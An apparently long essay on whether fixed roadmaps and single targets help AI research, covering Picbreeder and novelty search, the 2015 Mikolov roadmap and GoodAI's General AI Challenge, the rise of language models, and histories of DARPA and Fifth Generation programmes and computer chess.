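Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, was able to draw the skull when given it as a target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers, gave it new random weights and trained it to draw the skull. The result looked identical to the Picbreeder skull. Gradient descent failed with the original, irregular wiring, so success depended on a suitable network as well as on the method.

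This weakens the broader conclusion from the failed runs, because a target that is deceptive for a program making random changes can still be easy to reach for one that can calculate which changes will help.

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks drew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers. Changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. The trained network had no such symmetry until its final layer, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture. They call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network stores one idea in several separate pieces and unrelated ideas interfere with each other.

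The two networks give the same output at every point, so they can't be distinguished by testing the finished picture, but one is a much better starting point for drawing a different face. If this is common, a research team that keeps whichever system passes a milestone test may keep one that is a worse starting point for later work.

There is much less evidence that large language models have the same fault. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This is consistent with the model using separate circuits to add different things, though it is one example from an old model. They present their paper as a reason to investigate and do not claim that Picbreeder's search method is better.

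Later experiments suggest that a network trained toward a target can still be tidy. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept Picbreeder's wiring, reset the other weights and trained the network on the target picture. It recovered some of the symmetrical structure. They also trained ordinary networks and removed units that duplicated others, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left a more orderly network. Other ways of cutting to the same size did not make the network more orderly. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

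*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which Stanley and Lehman co-wrote, adds a second network trained to compress and then reconstruct the activity inside the first. The first network has to match its target while keeping its internal activity easy to compress. On the butterfly picture, this produced visibly more regular structure. In a separate test on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, the method reached 99% accuracy on problems held back from training in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

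Kumar and colleagues had hinted that good structure might require an open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues now think gradient descent may be able to produce it with the right additional pressure. The problem in the skull experiment may therefore have been that training rewarded only matching the target.

### When novelty is not enough

Removing two outer walls made novelty search almost useless in the hard maze. Robots could earn a high novelty score by heading into empty space in slightly different directions, without learning anything about mazes. Goal-directed search did no better, so removing the target didn't clearly hurt performance, though it hardly helped.

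*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites several studies in which novelty search did badly because the space of possible behaviours was very large or included things unrelated to the task. According to *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017), most of the search can then take place in regions that will never lead to anything useful.

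Novelty search doesn't seem to fail just because the space of possible behaviors is large. Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by its position at 200 moments, or 400 numbers, and novelty search still reliably solved the enclosed hard maze. The walls still limited what a robot could do. Lehman and Stanley expect more difficulty with tasks such as classification, where nothing similar limits the possible behaviors. There are countless new ways to mislabel a set of photographs, and hardly any are useful. Much of AI research probably also offers many new things to try, few of them useful.

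Quality-diversity methods still score solutions, but they also look for variety. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into the cells of a grid according to features the experimenter chooses. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) explains that the program picks solutions from the grid, changes copies of them, and tests the results. A new solution takes its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

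Suppose the grid sorts walking robots by their number of legs. An early two-legged robot will probably be slower than the best four-legged one, and a search for speed alone would discard it. In the grid it competes only with other two-legged robots, so it survives and can have faster descendants.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, tested this kind of method on the Picbreeder pictures. It matched them far better than a search for resemblance alone. Keeping a varied collection of intermediate results therefore removed much of the harm of searching for a target, even though the program still had one.

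Methods such as MAP-Elites do not always have this advantage. In *Quality and Diversity in Evolutionary Modular Robotics* (2020), MAP-Elites and an ordinary single-objective search produced equally good solutions to a movement task, although MAP-Elites explored many more body shapes. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that most studies compare these methods with single-objective search, and few compare them with older methods that pursue several objectives or solutions at once. Some of their advantage may therefore come from being compared with weak alternatives.

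Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, have used a similar archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, repeatedly chooses an agent from its archive and has it rewrite its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming problems. An agent that still works can stay in the archive even if it scores below the best one, and may have better descendants. The score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. A version without this open-ended exploration did worse. The search still depended heavily on the benchmark, since agents with higher scores were more likely to be chosen as parents.

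### Easy tasks first

There is a good case for roadmaps when rewards are rare. Suppose a learner has to make ten choices between two options, and receives a reward only if all ten are right. It needs 1,024 attempts on average by guessing. If a teacher also rewards it for getting the first five right, it needs about 32 attempts for each half, or 64 in total.

The saving depends on the halfway reward being correct. If the teacher insists on a wrong choice among the first five, a learner that keeps what it was taught will never finish, whereas one that receives no help will finish after about a thousand attempts.

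When a learner gets useful feedback on every example, order matters much less. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tested this on image classification in 2021, using thousands of easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orderings. On standard datasets, an easy-to-hard order had only a marginal benefit, and random orders did as well or better. Starting with easy examples helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

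This is only indirect evidence about the 2015 roadmap, which orders different tasks that build on each other. The roadmap's Learner also gets rewards mostly at the end of a task, so its situation is closer to the guessing game than to image classification. There was good reason to want ordered tasks, but text prediction gives large language models feedback at every step, which removes much of the need for that order.

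The size of each step can matter for another reason. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. One of their examples is a V-shaped graph. They built some networks by hand so that a single internal mechanism drew both arms, and trained others in the usual way. They then retrained both kinds on the right arm only, repeatedly making it steeper and returning it to its original slope.

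The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better, but retraining could damage them too when the new slope was too far from the old one. So a sequence of small steps can protect what a network has already learned, provided that the network learned it in an orderly way and the steps suit that network. This supports gradual teaching, but it gives less support to a fixed syllabus, because two networks with the same test results may be ready for different next lessons.

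### From search programs to researchers

When a robot reaches a dead end, the search program has only the robot's score to guide it. Researchers can ask why they are stuck, map the problem and accept a temporary loss because they expect a later gain. A misleading target should therefore harm researchers less than it harms a search program, at least where they have a theory they can use to predict something about the route, though early AGI research had little such theory.

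Kumar and colleagues describe how a Picbreeder visitor who started with an egg could switch to a teapot when one turned up. Researchers can also change goals in this way, unless a grant or a roadmap commits them to their original goal.

Picbreeder is the closest of these experiments to a research community because its visitors worked separately and built on each other's published results. Visitors had their own goals, but the site had no overall goal. In the version with AI models, Earle and colleagues gave the models different personalities and found that using more personalities widened the range of pictures but also added more nondescript and noisy ones to the collection. A field that encourages many approaches should probably expect both effects.

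The maze experiments differ from AGI development most in the resources each attempt takes. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, but each was a short simulation. Nobody could make 35,000 attempts to build AGI at full scale. People write roadmaps partly to avoid wasted attempts, and a plan only somewhat better than guessing may be worth having when each attempt takes years. Small experiments need far fewer resources, so early research has more room for undirected exploration than the construction of a very large system does.

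The maze experiments show that following a reasonable-looking target can be as bad as choosing at random. They don't show how often AI research is like the hard maze, because Lehman and Stanley built that maze to be deceptive. A more direct test would give some research teams a fixed roadmap, others a roadmap they could revise, and others only the final goal. Running this test with people would be very expensive. Earle and colleagues propose using AI agents in place of people to study open-ended discovery, and the same approach could make this test affordable. However, agents trained on similar data might all get stuck in the same places.

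## How the roadmap's own tasks fared, and what was built instead

Facebook's researchers turned the roadmap into software that anyone could download. Baroni and colleagues presented it in January 2017 as CommAI, short for communication-based AI. It keeps the main features of the roadmap's kindergarten, including instructions in simple English, messages sent one bit at a time and no separate test at the end.

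Baroni and colleagues considered these features prerequisites for teaching a machine more advanced skills. They did not claim that a machine meeting them would be fully intelligent, so they claimed less for CommAI than the roadmap had for its levels.

### Puzzles about letters

The paper's sample tasks, CommAI-mini, have no apples or walls. They are puzzles about strings of letters. In one, the environment sends this question:

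"description: AB and CF; verify: ABCFABAB."

The learner has to decide whether the string consists only of the blocks AB and CF and uses both. ABCFABAB splits into AB, CF, AB and AB, so the right answer is "true" followed by a full stop, which earns a reward of 1. ABABABAB would be false because CF is missing, and ABCFAXAB would be false because AX is not one of the two blocks. After a wrong answer, the environment supplies the right one.

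A programmer could write a short program to solve these puzzles, but the learner starts without knowing that bits form letters or that "verify" is an instruction. At eight bits per character, the question is 328 bits long and the answer is 40 bits long. A learner that sent random bits would produce the answer about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. It could do much better by using the right answer, which the environment gives after each mistake, but it would first have to learn to read that feedback.

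The tasks form five sets:

1. One block, repeated. For "AB", the string ABAB is correct. The learner must remember a block and compare the string with it.
2. Alternatives, such as "FAB or GH or MIL". The learner makes the same comparison but has to remember several blocks.
3. Combinations with "and", as in the example above. The learner must also keep track of which blocks have appeared.
4. Exclusions, such as "not AB and anything". ADFCFHGHADDDB is correct because no A comes directly before a B. The learner now has to check that something is absent.
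5. Production. The learner gets any of these descriptions and has to write a matching string itself.

Baroni and colleagues expected a learner that can recombine its skills to master the fifth set much faster after learning the other four. Memorisation is hopeless because the letters change from one question to the next. There are 17,576 possible three-letter blocks and about 154 million pairs of them, before counting the strings to check. A learner can often pass the fifth set by giving the shortest string that fits, a loophole that Baroni and colleagues suggest closing by asking for two different strings.

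They conjectured that no machine-learning method of the time could solve even these tasks without "astronomical amounts of training examples", but reported no experiment to support this. They hoped the tasks would prompt researchers to invent new kinds of model.

### The General AI Challenge

GoodAI, the Prague company with its own staged roadmap, soon tested the tasks in a public competition, the General AI Challenge. Rosa (2017) announced it on 15 February 2017, with $50,000 in prizes for the first round and $5 million planned over several years. Quartz reported that Mikolov and Baroni were overseeing the competition.

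The first round was about gradual learning, in which the skills an agent has learned help it learn each new one faster. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, define this by counting steps. An agent that has learned tasks 1 and 2 should need fewer steps to learn task 3 than the same agent starting from nothing. Learning task 3 also must not make it forget task 2, so if it returns to task 2, the number of steps it needs may grow only by a fixed factor. Feyereisl and colleagues admit that learning task 3 faster is evidence of gradual learning but doesn't prove it.

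GoodAI thought the CommAI-mini tasks were far too hard for an agent without prior knowledge, so it added simpler "micro-tasks" that led up to them. It also replaced single bits with bytes. According to the code of the General AI Challenge, an agent normally had to give ten correct answers in a row to pass one instance of a micro-task. Once the agent had seen everything it needed, it had 50 questions to do this. If it failed, it could practise a little longer before a new instance began. The agent got no signal when one task ended and another began.

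*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered for the round. GoodAI received 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. The company tested the agents for up to 24 hours each on a secret curriculum that modified and extended the public one. To favour general solutions, it also added a "scrambler", which made the tasks considerably harder.

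No agent finished the curriculum. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the best one solved nearly 25% of the tasks, while some spent the whole 24 hours on the first task. The company therefore kept the $30,000 it had set aside for the best agents.

A jury that included Mikolov awarded the other prizes, which were for the most promising idea. It found the four best entries too similar to choose between and not yet convincing enough to win, so the finalists shared the second prize of $7,000. They were a retired astronaut, a software engineer, a physicist and an AI researcher.

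Stanley and Lehman propose that reviewers judge ideas without seeing the results. GoodAI's staff began choosing their shortlist this way, reading the papers without looking at how the agents had performed. The four papers they rated highest all came with agents that later did better than the rest. This suggests that experts can sometimes recognise a promising idea without a score, although the evidence is slight because there were so few entries. GoodAI found the judging harder than expected and decided to use only objective tests in future programming rounds.

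Rosa promised to repeat the gradual-learning round in 2018, and GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret for it. But according to GoodAI's *Round results*, the second round ran from January to May 2018 and asked for proposals on avoiding a dangerous race to build AGI. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* lists only these two rounds, with 72 submissions in total, which means the round on the AGI race drew far more submissions than the one on gradual learning.

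### Why nobody finished

The result fits the conjecture that existing methods could not solve the tasks, but eight agents are too few to test it well. Fewer than 3% of GoodAI's registrants submitted anything, compared with about 25% of registered teams (229 of 923) in OpenAI's 2018 contest on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. OpenAI's contestants could track their scores on a public leaderboard, and GoodAI later considered adding one. At least one GoodAI finalist worked on his entry in his spare time, for about 150 hours.

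Some of the difficulty came from the contest's design. GoodAI concluded that the byte interface had caused unnecessary technical problems and that some early tasks had moved on too quickly.

The failure is weak evidence about whether the tasks were in the right order. To test the order, GoodAI would have needed similar agents that trained on the same tasks in a different order, or went straight to the hardest ones. The contest also could not show whether the tasks lead to general intelligence, because nobody completed them.

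In a discussion under Rosa's announcement, a programmer said he had tried the simplest task and could not solve it. The right answer was always the same character, chosen at random from ten, and he recognised the rule only when he read the code. He predicted that nobody would solve every task, and suspected that writing small lessons to lead up to a hard one would be more difficult than building the AI.

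A GoodAI developer agreed that finding the right curriculum was half the problem. The company had no lessons that led up to the hardest examples in its specification. It had also tested the tasks on people. Some got stuck at the beginning, but somebody had solved every task, and people found the later ones easier because they could use what they already knew.

So the order of difficulty for people was partly the reverse of the order intended for machines. This is a problem for any roadmap based on its designers' sense of what is basic. GoodAI looked for a more objective measure, and Feyereisl and colleagues proposed ranking tasks by how much information a perfect model of the task would have to keep track of. A task with four equally likely internal states would score log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and one with sixteen would score 4 bits. They left it to later work to build better curricula with this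 measure. Even a perfect ranking of this kind would not account for what a particular learner already knows.

### Language models begin with reading

In June 2017, while contestants were still working on their agents, a team mostly from Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. Earlier language networks usually read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words with each other at once and calculates how much each should affect the interpretation of the others. This makes it much faster to train on large amounts of text.

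Gomez, who had welcomed the roadmap's idea of a machine that grows, was one of the eight designers of the Transformer, which does not grow. They tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. Mikolov and colleagues thought that solving narrow, practical problems of this kind would not produce a general machine. The Transformer supports Stanley and Lehman's argument because it was a stepping stone to something its first tests did not measure. But its designers were also trying to beat the best translation scores, so their benchmark did not stop them from finding it.

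OpenAI then trained Transformers to predict the next piece of text, first on books and later on web pages. Its GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. If a user wrote three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model would translate the fourth. Its weights did not change, so it retained nothing from the examples once the prompt was gone.

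Mikolov and colleagues had put learning word meanings from large amounts of text near the end of their plan, after the machine could read. Language models start with the text and learn to read in the same process. They also learn from people's writing from the start, although Mikolov and colleagues had warned that contact with people might be strongly misleading before the machine had mastered the simulation.

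Mikolov knew well how much a machine could learn from text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, his 2013 paper with three colleagues at Google, mentions word vectors trained on more than 100 billion words. He told TU Delft that he first generated text with a neural language model in 2007 and knew immediately that this was the future. The roadmap's order was therefore a deliberate choice that reflected its authors' worry about memorisation.

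The conjecture about astronomical numbers of examples has largely survived. A language model of 2026 can answer the puzzle about AB and CF from a typed prompt, but it has learned from trillions of words, whereas a child has usually heard fewer than 100 million by age 13. Researchers got around the problem by supplying the enormous amount of data that Baroni and colleagues had wanted to do without.

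### The roadmap and the systems of 2026

The table compares what Mikolov and colleagues wanted with what the leading AI systems can do in 2026.

| Feature | The 2015 roadmap | Leading systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language interface | People set tasks and give feedback in ordinary language | Yes |
| Learning from few examples | About as fast as a person with similar knowledge | Often, within a prompt, but only after training on vast amounts of text |
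| Composition of skills | The machine combines stored skills and keeps the result | It combines skills readily, but usually keeps the result only if it saves it outside the network |
| Lasting memory | The machine stores facts and skills inside itself | Mostly separate files and databases, since the weights seldom change after training |
| Growing structure | New units appear as tasks require | No, the number of weights is fixed |
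| Bit-level input | A single stream of bits | No, mainly tokens, images and sound |
| Use of the Internet | A late skill, which depends on reading | Yes, and text from the Internet is also the first training material |
| Writing programs | An expected result of success | Yes, including very large programs |

Mikolov and colleagues were most clearly right about what people would want from the machine. They expected it to automate much of computer programming by letting people describe what they wanted in ordinary language, which is how programmers now work with coding agents.

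The roadmap's proposals about how to build the machine were the least successful. GoodAI had already given up single bits in 2017, and later planned to restrict its interface to printable characters. Fixed networks have also gone much further than the roadmap suggested they would. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, described in *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, has 120 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them for each token. Different parts of the network can therefore handle different inputs, but the network doesn't add new parts as it learns.

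The roadmap describes a kind of memory that researchers still want and do not have. Nemotron 3 Super can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. But the text from its first stage of training ends in June 2025, and using the model does not add to what its weights store. Developers compensate by keeping notes that the system can look up later. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025, are folders of instructions and programs that its model Claude opens when a task needs them. This is close to the roadmap's idea of storing a procedure under the name "prepare breakfast", except that the procedure is stored in a folder instead of the network.

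GoodAI's *Long-Term Memory* points out that having the right information available is not always enough. In *Beyond Prompts*, Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) gave language models several tasks in one long conversation and kept switching between them. The models generally did well on each task alone but struggled when the tasks were mixed. Agents in the 2017 contest faced a similar difficulty, since they also had to cope with a continuous stream of changing tasks.

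*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) tested LLM agents on four abilities: finding stored facts, learning during use, understanding long material and discarding outdated information. None of the methods tested mastered all four. Kahn's *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (February 2026) still described continual learning as a major open challenge.

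The roadmap's practice of judging systems by how quickly they learn new skills has also lasted, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* does the same. GPT-6 Astra came close to a full score on ARC-AGI-3 only when it could keep its reasoning between requests. For these tasks at least, a better way of retaining recent work closed most of the gap to a full score, without a network that grows.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

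In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, tried to explain why simple methods with a lot of computing power so often win. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress eventually levels off. The breakthrough then comes from general methods, above all search and learning, that keep improving as computers get faster. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

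The roadmap also cautioned against coding knowledge by hand, but its lessons built in assumptions about how learning should proceed. People had to script the Teacher, list the acceptable answers and decide which skills came first. A learner that outgrew the lessons would have to wait for people to write more, whereas a language model could train on more of the text that already existed, at least until developers began to run short of good text.

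Sutton's argument counts against hand-written levels as a route to AGI, though it is a generalisation from past successes, not a law. It also supports language models less than their success might suggest. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits, and that the next advances will come from agents that learn mainly by acting and observing the results, as the roadmap's Learner was meant to do.

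Mikolov gives computing power less credit than Sutton does. He told TU Delft that it was secondary to learning how to use neural networks correctly, and that his 2010 code would have beaten the language models of the 1990s even on 1990s computers and data. Both can be partly right, since more computing power helps only once researchers have a method that works, and the Transformer succeeded partly because it made good use of that power.

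### The right abilities and the wrong route

Mikolov and colleagues arguably chose the right abilities but the wrong way to teach them. Language models learned to converse, search the web and write programs without the kindergarten, so the levels were unnecessary for these abilities, although the roadmap had never claimed that they were the only way. Armand Joulin, who co-wrote the roadmap, later co-authored LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta, Facebook's parent company, released in 2023.

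A more favourable reading is based on what developers do after the first stage of training, when they reward the model for solving problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started with a model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the right format, but gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model's share of correct answers on problems from a demanding American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

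DeepSeek trained with rewards that came only at the end of a task, as the roadmap proposed. Its finished model was also trained in four stages that alternated between learning from examples and learning from rewards. Such sparse rewards and staged training both proved useful, so dismissing the roadmap in 2020 because GPT-3 had been built without either would have been too hasty.

But DeepSeek's experiment also shows why it mattered to start with text. Before the rewards began, the model already got about one answer in six right, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. A learner that sends random bits gets the right answer to a CommAI puzzle about once in a trillion attempts. The roadmap relied on very easy lessons to make early successes more likely, whereas language models get them by learning to imitate text first. DeepSeek also worked out its stages by experimenting on an existing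 model, which is much easier than fixing them before anyone has a machine to teach.

The first reading therefore fits the order of the levels better, and the second supports some of the training methods. Language models don't learn continually from far fewer examples, so their success doesn't show whether a machine that did would need something more like the roadmap's lessons.

The roadmap also seems to have done little damage. Few people followed it, and the researchers who built language models were free to ignore it. The harm that critics of fixed plans expect would have occurred only if major funders had adopted the roadmap's levels and turned away work on text prediction, which did not happen.

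### Mikolov after the roadmap

Mikolov's career gives evidence both for and against shared targets. When he began work on language models, researchers mostly tested them on private data and did not publish their code, so nobody could check their claimed improvements. Around 2010 he released his code and a standard set of text for comparing models. He told TU Delft that language modelling had been practically dead before the release and then took off. A public benchmark therefore helped start the line of work that led to large language models.

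He later blamed the same habits for keeping the field in a local optimum, because a student with a new idea has to compete with models that many people have improved for years. He compared academics who compete with large companies to runners racing against cyclists. He proposed that some conference papers compete under a computing limit, with code that must finish training within a set number of hours on a standard machine. Papers would still be judged by a score, but ideas that need little computing would have a better chance.

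Mikolov's research moved towards complex systems, in which simple rules produce behaviour that nobody specified. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and elaborate moving patterns can appear. Mikolov wants AI that becomes more complex by itself in a similar way. He contributed to *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (2019), and in 2020 he and colleagues described an artificial chemistry in which small pieces of program react and combine at random. *Tomáš Mikolov*, his page at the Prague research centre RICAIP, compares the AI he hopes for to complex life, which evolved gradually.

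This brings him close to Stanley and Lehman, since nobody has to choose the intermediate steps. But he is more sceptical of evolutionary algorithms. He told TU Delft that they make random changes, keep whatever improves the score and soon stagnate, which he does not consider real evolution. Novelty search was meant to avoid this stagnation, and Mikolov's collaborator Hugo Cisneros cites work on it in his thesis, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023). These complex systems have not yet produced anything that competes with language models, so they are no more proven as a route to AGI than the roadmap was.

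Mikolov has since gone back to language models, and he now looks for a better design by starting from models that are already trained. He is on leave from the research centre and is chief scientist of BottleCap AI, a Czech company he founded with Jaroslav Beck and David Herel. Lupa.cz's *BottleCap, úspornější umělá inteligence od Mikolova a Becka, získala investici* reports that the company opposes the usual reliance on more computing power, which it says raises costs without a matching gain in ability. In January 2026 Mikolov said in CzechCrunch's *Jaroslav Beck a Tomáš Mikolov získávají 150 milionů pro svůj AI startup* that further progress requires new architectures. Sedlák's *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu* reports that the company released a more economical version of a Google model later that year.

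## Case histories of planned programmes and single targets

Few researchers followed the 2015 roadmap, so its history is poor evidence of what happens when a large group works to a plan for years. Governments in the United States and Japan paid for several programmes of that kind between 1971 and 1993. AI researchers have also spent decades pursuing two targets, winning at chess and passing the Turing test.

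### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a programme to build a machine that could understand continuous speech. A committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had advised against it, and by Roberts's account Pierce thought the task impossible. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers cut this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to fund it for five more.

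The advisers also set numerical targets, and in September 1976 a program called Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat them.

| Measure | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computer instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | About 28 million |

In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy calls the DARPA speech programme's goal one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. He led the Carnegie Mellon work, so he had reason to view the result favourably. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

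They could disagree because nobody had settled the details of the test in 1971. Vocabulary size is a poor measure of how hard a task is, since the difficulty depends on how many words can come next. Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted a fixed network, in which on average about 33 of the thousand words in the vocabulary could follow any given word. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon program, misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. The specification had left the choice of grammar open, and that choice could decide whether a system passed.

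J.C.R. Licklider, one of the advisers, later said that the project had met its main objectives but had no conspicuously good device to show for it. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, drew a broader lesson about "the dangers of prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones on an underdeveloped field". But politics may also have ended the programme. In 1969 Congress had restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and by the mid-1970s DARPA was moving money away from undirected work.

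The target seems to have done little harm to the research itself. Reddy estimated that a designer faced between one million and 100 million possible systems. His group built a series of "throw-away" systems to learn from, rather than committing to a single careful design. The first was Hearsay-I, in 1972. Dragon followed in 1974 and used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states and calculates which chain most probably produced the sounds. Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Harpy combined the best features of both and dropped Dragon's transition probabilities.

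Those probabilities turned out to be the part of the work that lasted. James Baker, who wrote Dragon, founded a company of the same name with Janet Baker in 1982, and in 1997 it sold a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Researchers at IBM developed similar statistical methods, so the advance did not come from DARPA's programme alone. Still, a manager who had kept only Harpy, the system that met the target, would have discarded the more valuable idea.

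### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry prescribed much more. In 1982 it opened a research institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi and gave it ten years, in three phases, to produce a new kind of computer. The machine was to reason with stored knowledge and eventually converse in ordinary language. Fuchi's group also decided in advance that the machines would run logic programs, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions.

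The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second. One inference is a step such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are mortal and he is a man. Computers of the early 1980s performed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 a second, and the project aimed for 100 million to a billion.

The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, a little over $400 million. By 1992 the institute had built parallel machines with up to 512 processors that exceeded 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of its most precise target. It did not produce a machine that could converse, and Japanese computer makers had little use for what it did produce. Ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and the ministry eventually gave the software away.

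The Fifth Generation project is a clear case of researchers reaching a milestone without getting much closer to the goal. Faster inference helps only if somebody has already put the right knowledge into rules, and that was the hard part. Neural networks revived in the middle of the project, but a plan built around logic had no place for them. The ministry took them up in its next large computing project, which began in 1992. Fuchi's defenders can fairly say that the project trained many young researchers, and that nobody in 1982 could have been sure how quickly ordinary chips would improve. But the plan committed to special hardware for ten years, which made sense only if ordinary chips improved slowly.

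### Strategic Computing

The Japanese project alarmed the US government. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, names this as a motive for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983 with a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years.

DARPA drew the plan as a pyramid. Networks, design tools and chip factories formed the base, with microelectronics above them and new computer architectures above that. The next layer held machine abilities such as vision, speech, planning and expert systems. Near the top were three military applications: a robot vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. Each layer supplied the one above, and demand from the applications was supposed to drive development of the technology.

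The applications depended on a forecast. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how the DARPA manager Clinton Kelly helped to choose them by asking what the technology would probably be able to do and what would intrigue the armed services. If vision or expert systems fell behind, the project that relied on them would lack the technology it needed.

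Contractors on DARPA's ten-year programme struggled to meet the main milestones, either because the AI didn't work well enough or because they couldn't fit it into a larger system. The robot vehicle covered about a kilometre of road in 1985 at roughly walking pace. It later became faster, but was never close to being useful to the Army. DARPA turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling, and dropped the goal of machine intelligence well before the ten years were over.

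According to the publisher's summary of *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman's DARPA-commissioned history, the goal was a powerful organising principle for a set of related programmes but did not solve the problem of coordinating them. The book's chapter on the robot vehicle includes a section headed "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A contractor who has to show a vehicle following a particular road on a particular day has a strong incentive to tune the vehicle to that road.

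The programme also added about $435 million to federal spending on AI between 1984 and 1988, according to figures reproduced by the National Research Council. The budget tables class all of that money as applied research. Funding for basic AI research still roughly doubled over the same years, from $44 million to $86 million, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the complaints of the time suggest.

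Reviewers explain the outcome of Strategic Computing differently. *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of the goals were premature, and Levin and Maas similarly judge that DARPA was not yet on the runway. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in those years with almost no funding, and wonders what DARPA might have got by backing networks instead. That comparison relies on hindsight, since hundreds of other cheap projects from the same years led nowhere. The National Research Council makes a more useful comparison, noting that Strategic Computing, unlike the moon landings, needed fundamental advances in the underlying technology.

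### Chess

AI researchers chose chess as a target themselves, because it has exact rules and a clear result, and people regard good players as intelligent. There was no central budget. University groups and hobbyists did most of the work until IBM took it up, and the best-known prize, for the first program to defeat a reigning world champion, was $100,000. IBM's Deep Blue won it in 1997 by beating Garry Kasparov in a six-game match.

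John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was disappointed with computer chess. He liked to compare chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds quickly and cheaply. In *AI as Sport*, a 1997 article in *Science*, he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." McCarthy wanted to know how a player can pick a good move after considering very few, and he could learn little about that from a machine that examined some 200 million positions a second.

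The historian Nathan Ensmenger traced how this came about in *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Tournaments favoured one algorithm, minimax. A minimax program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best option.

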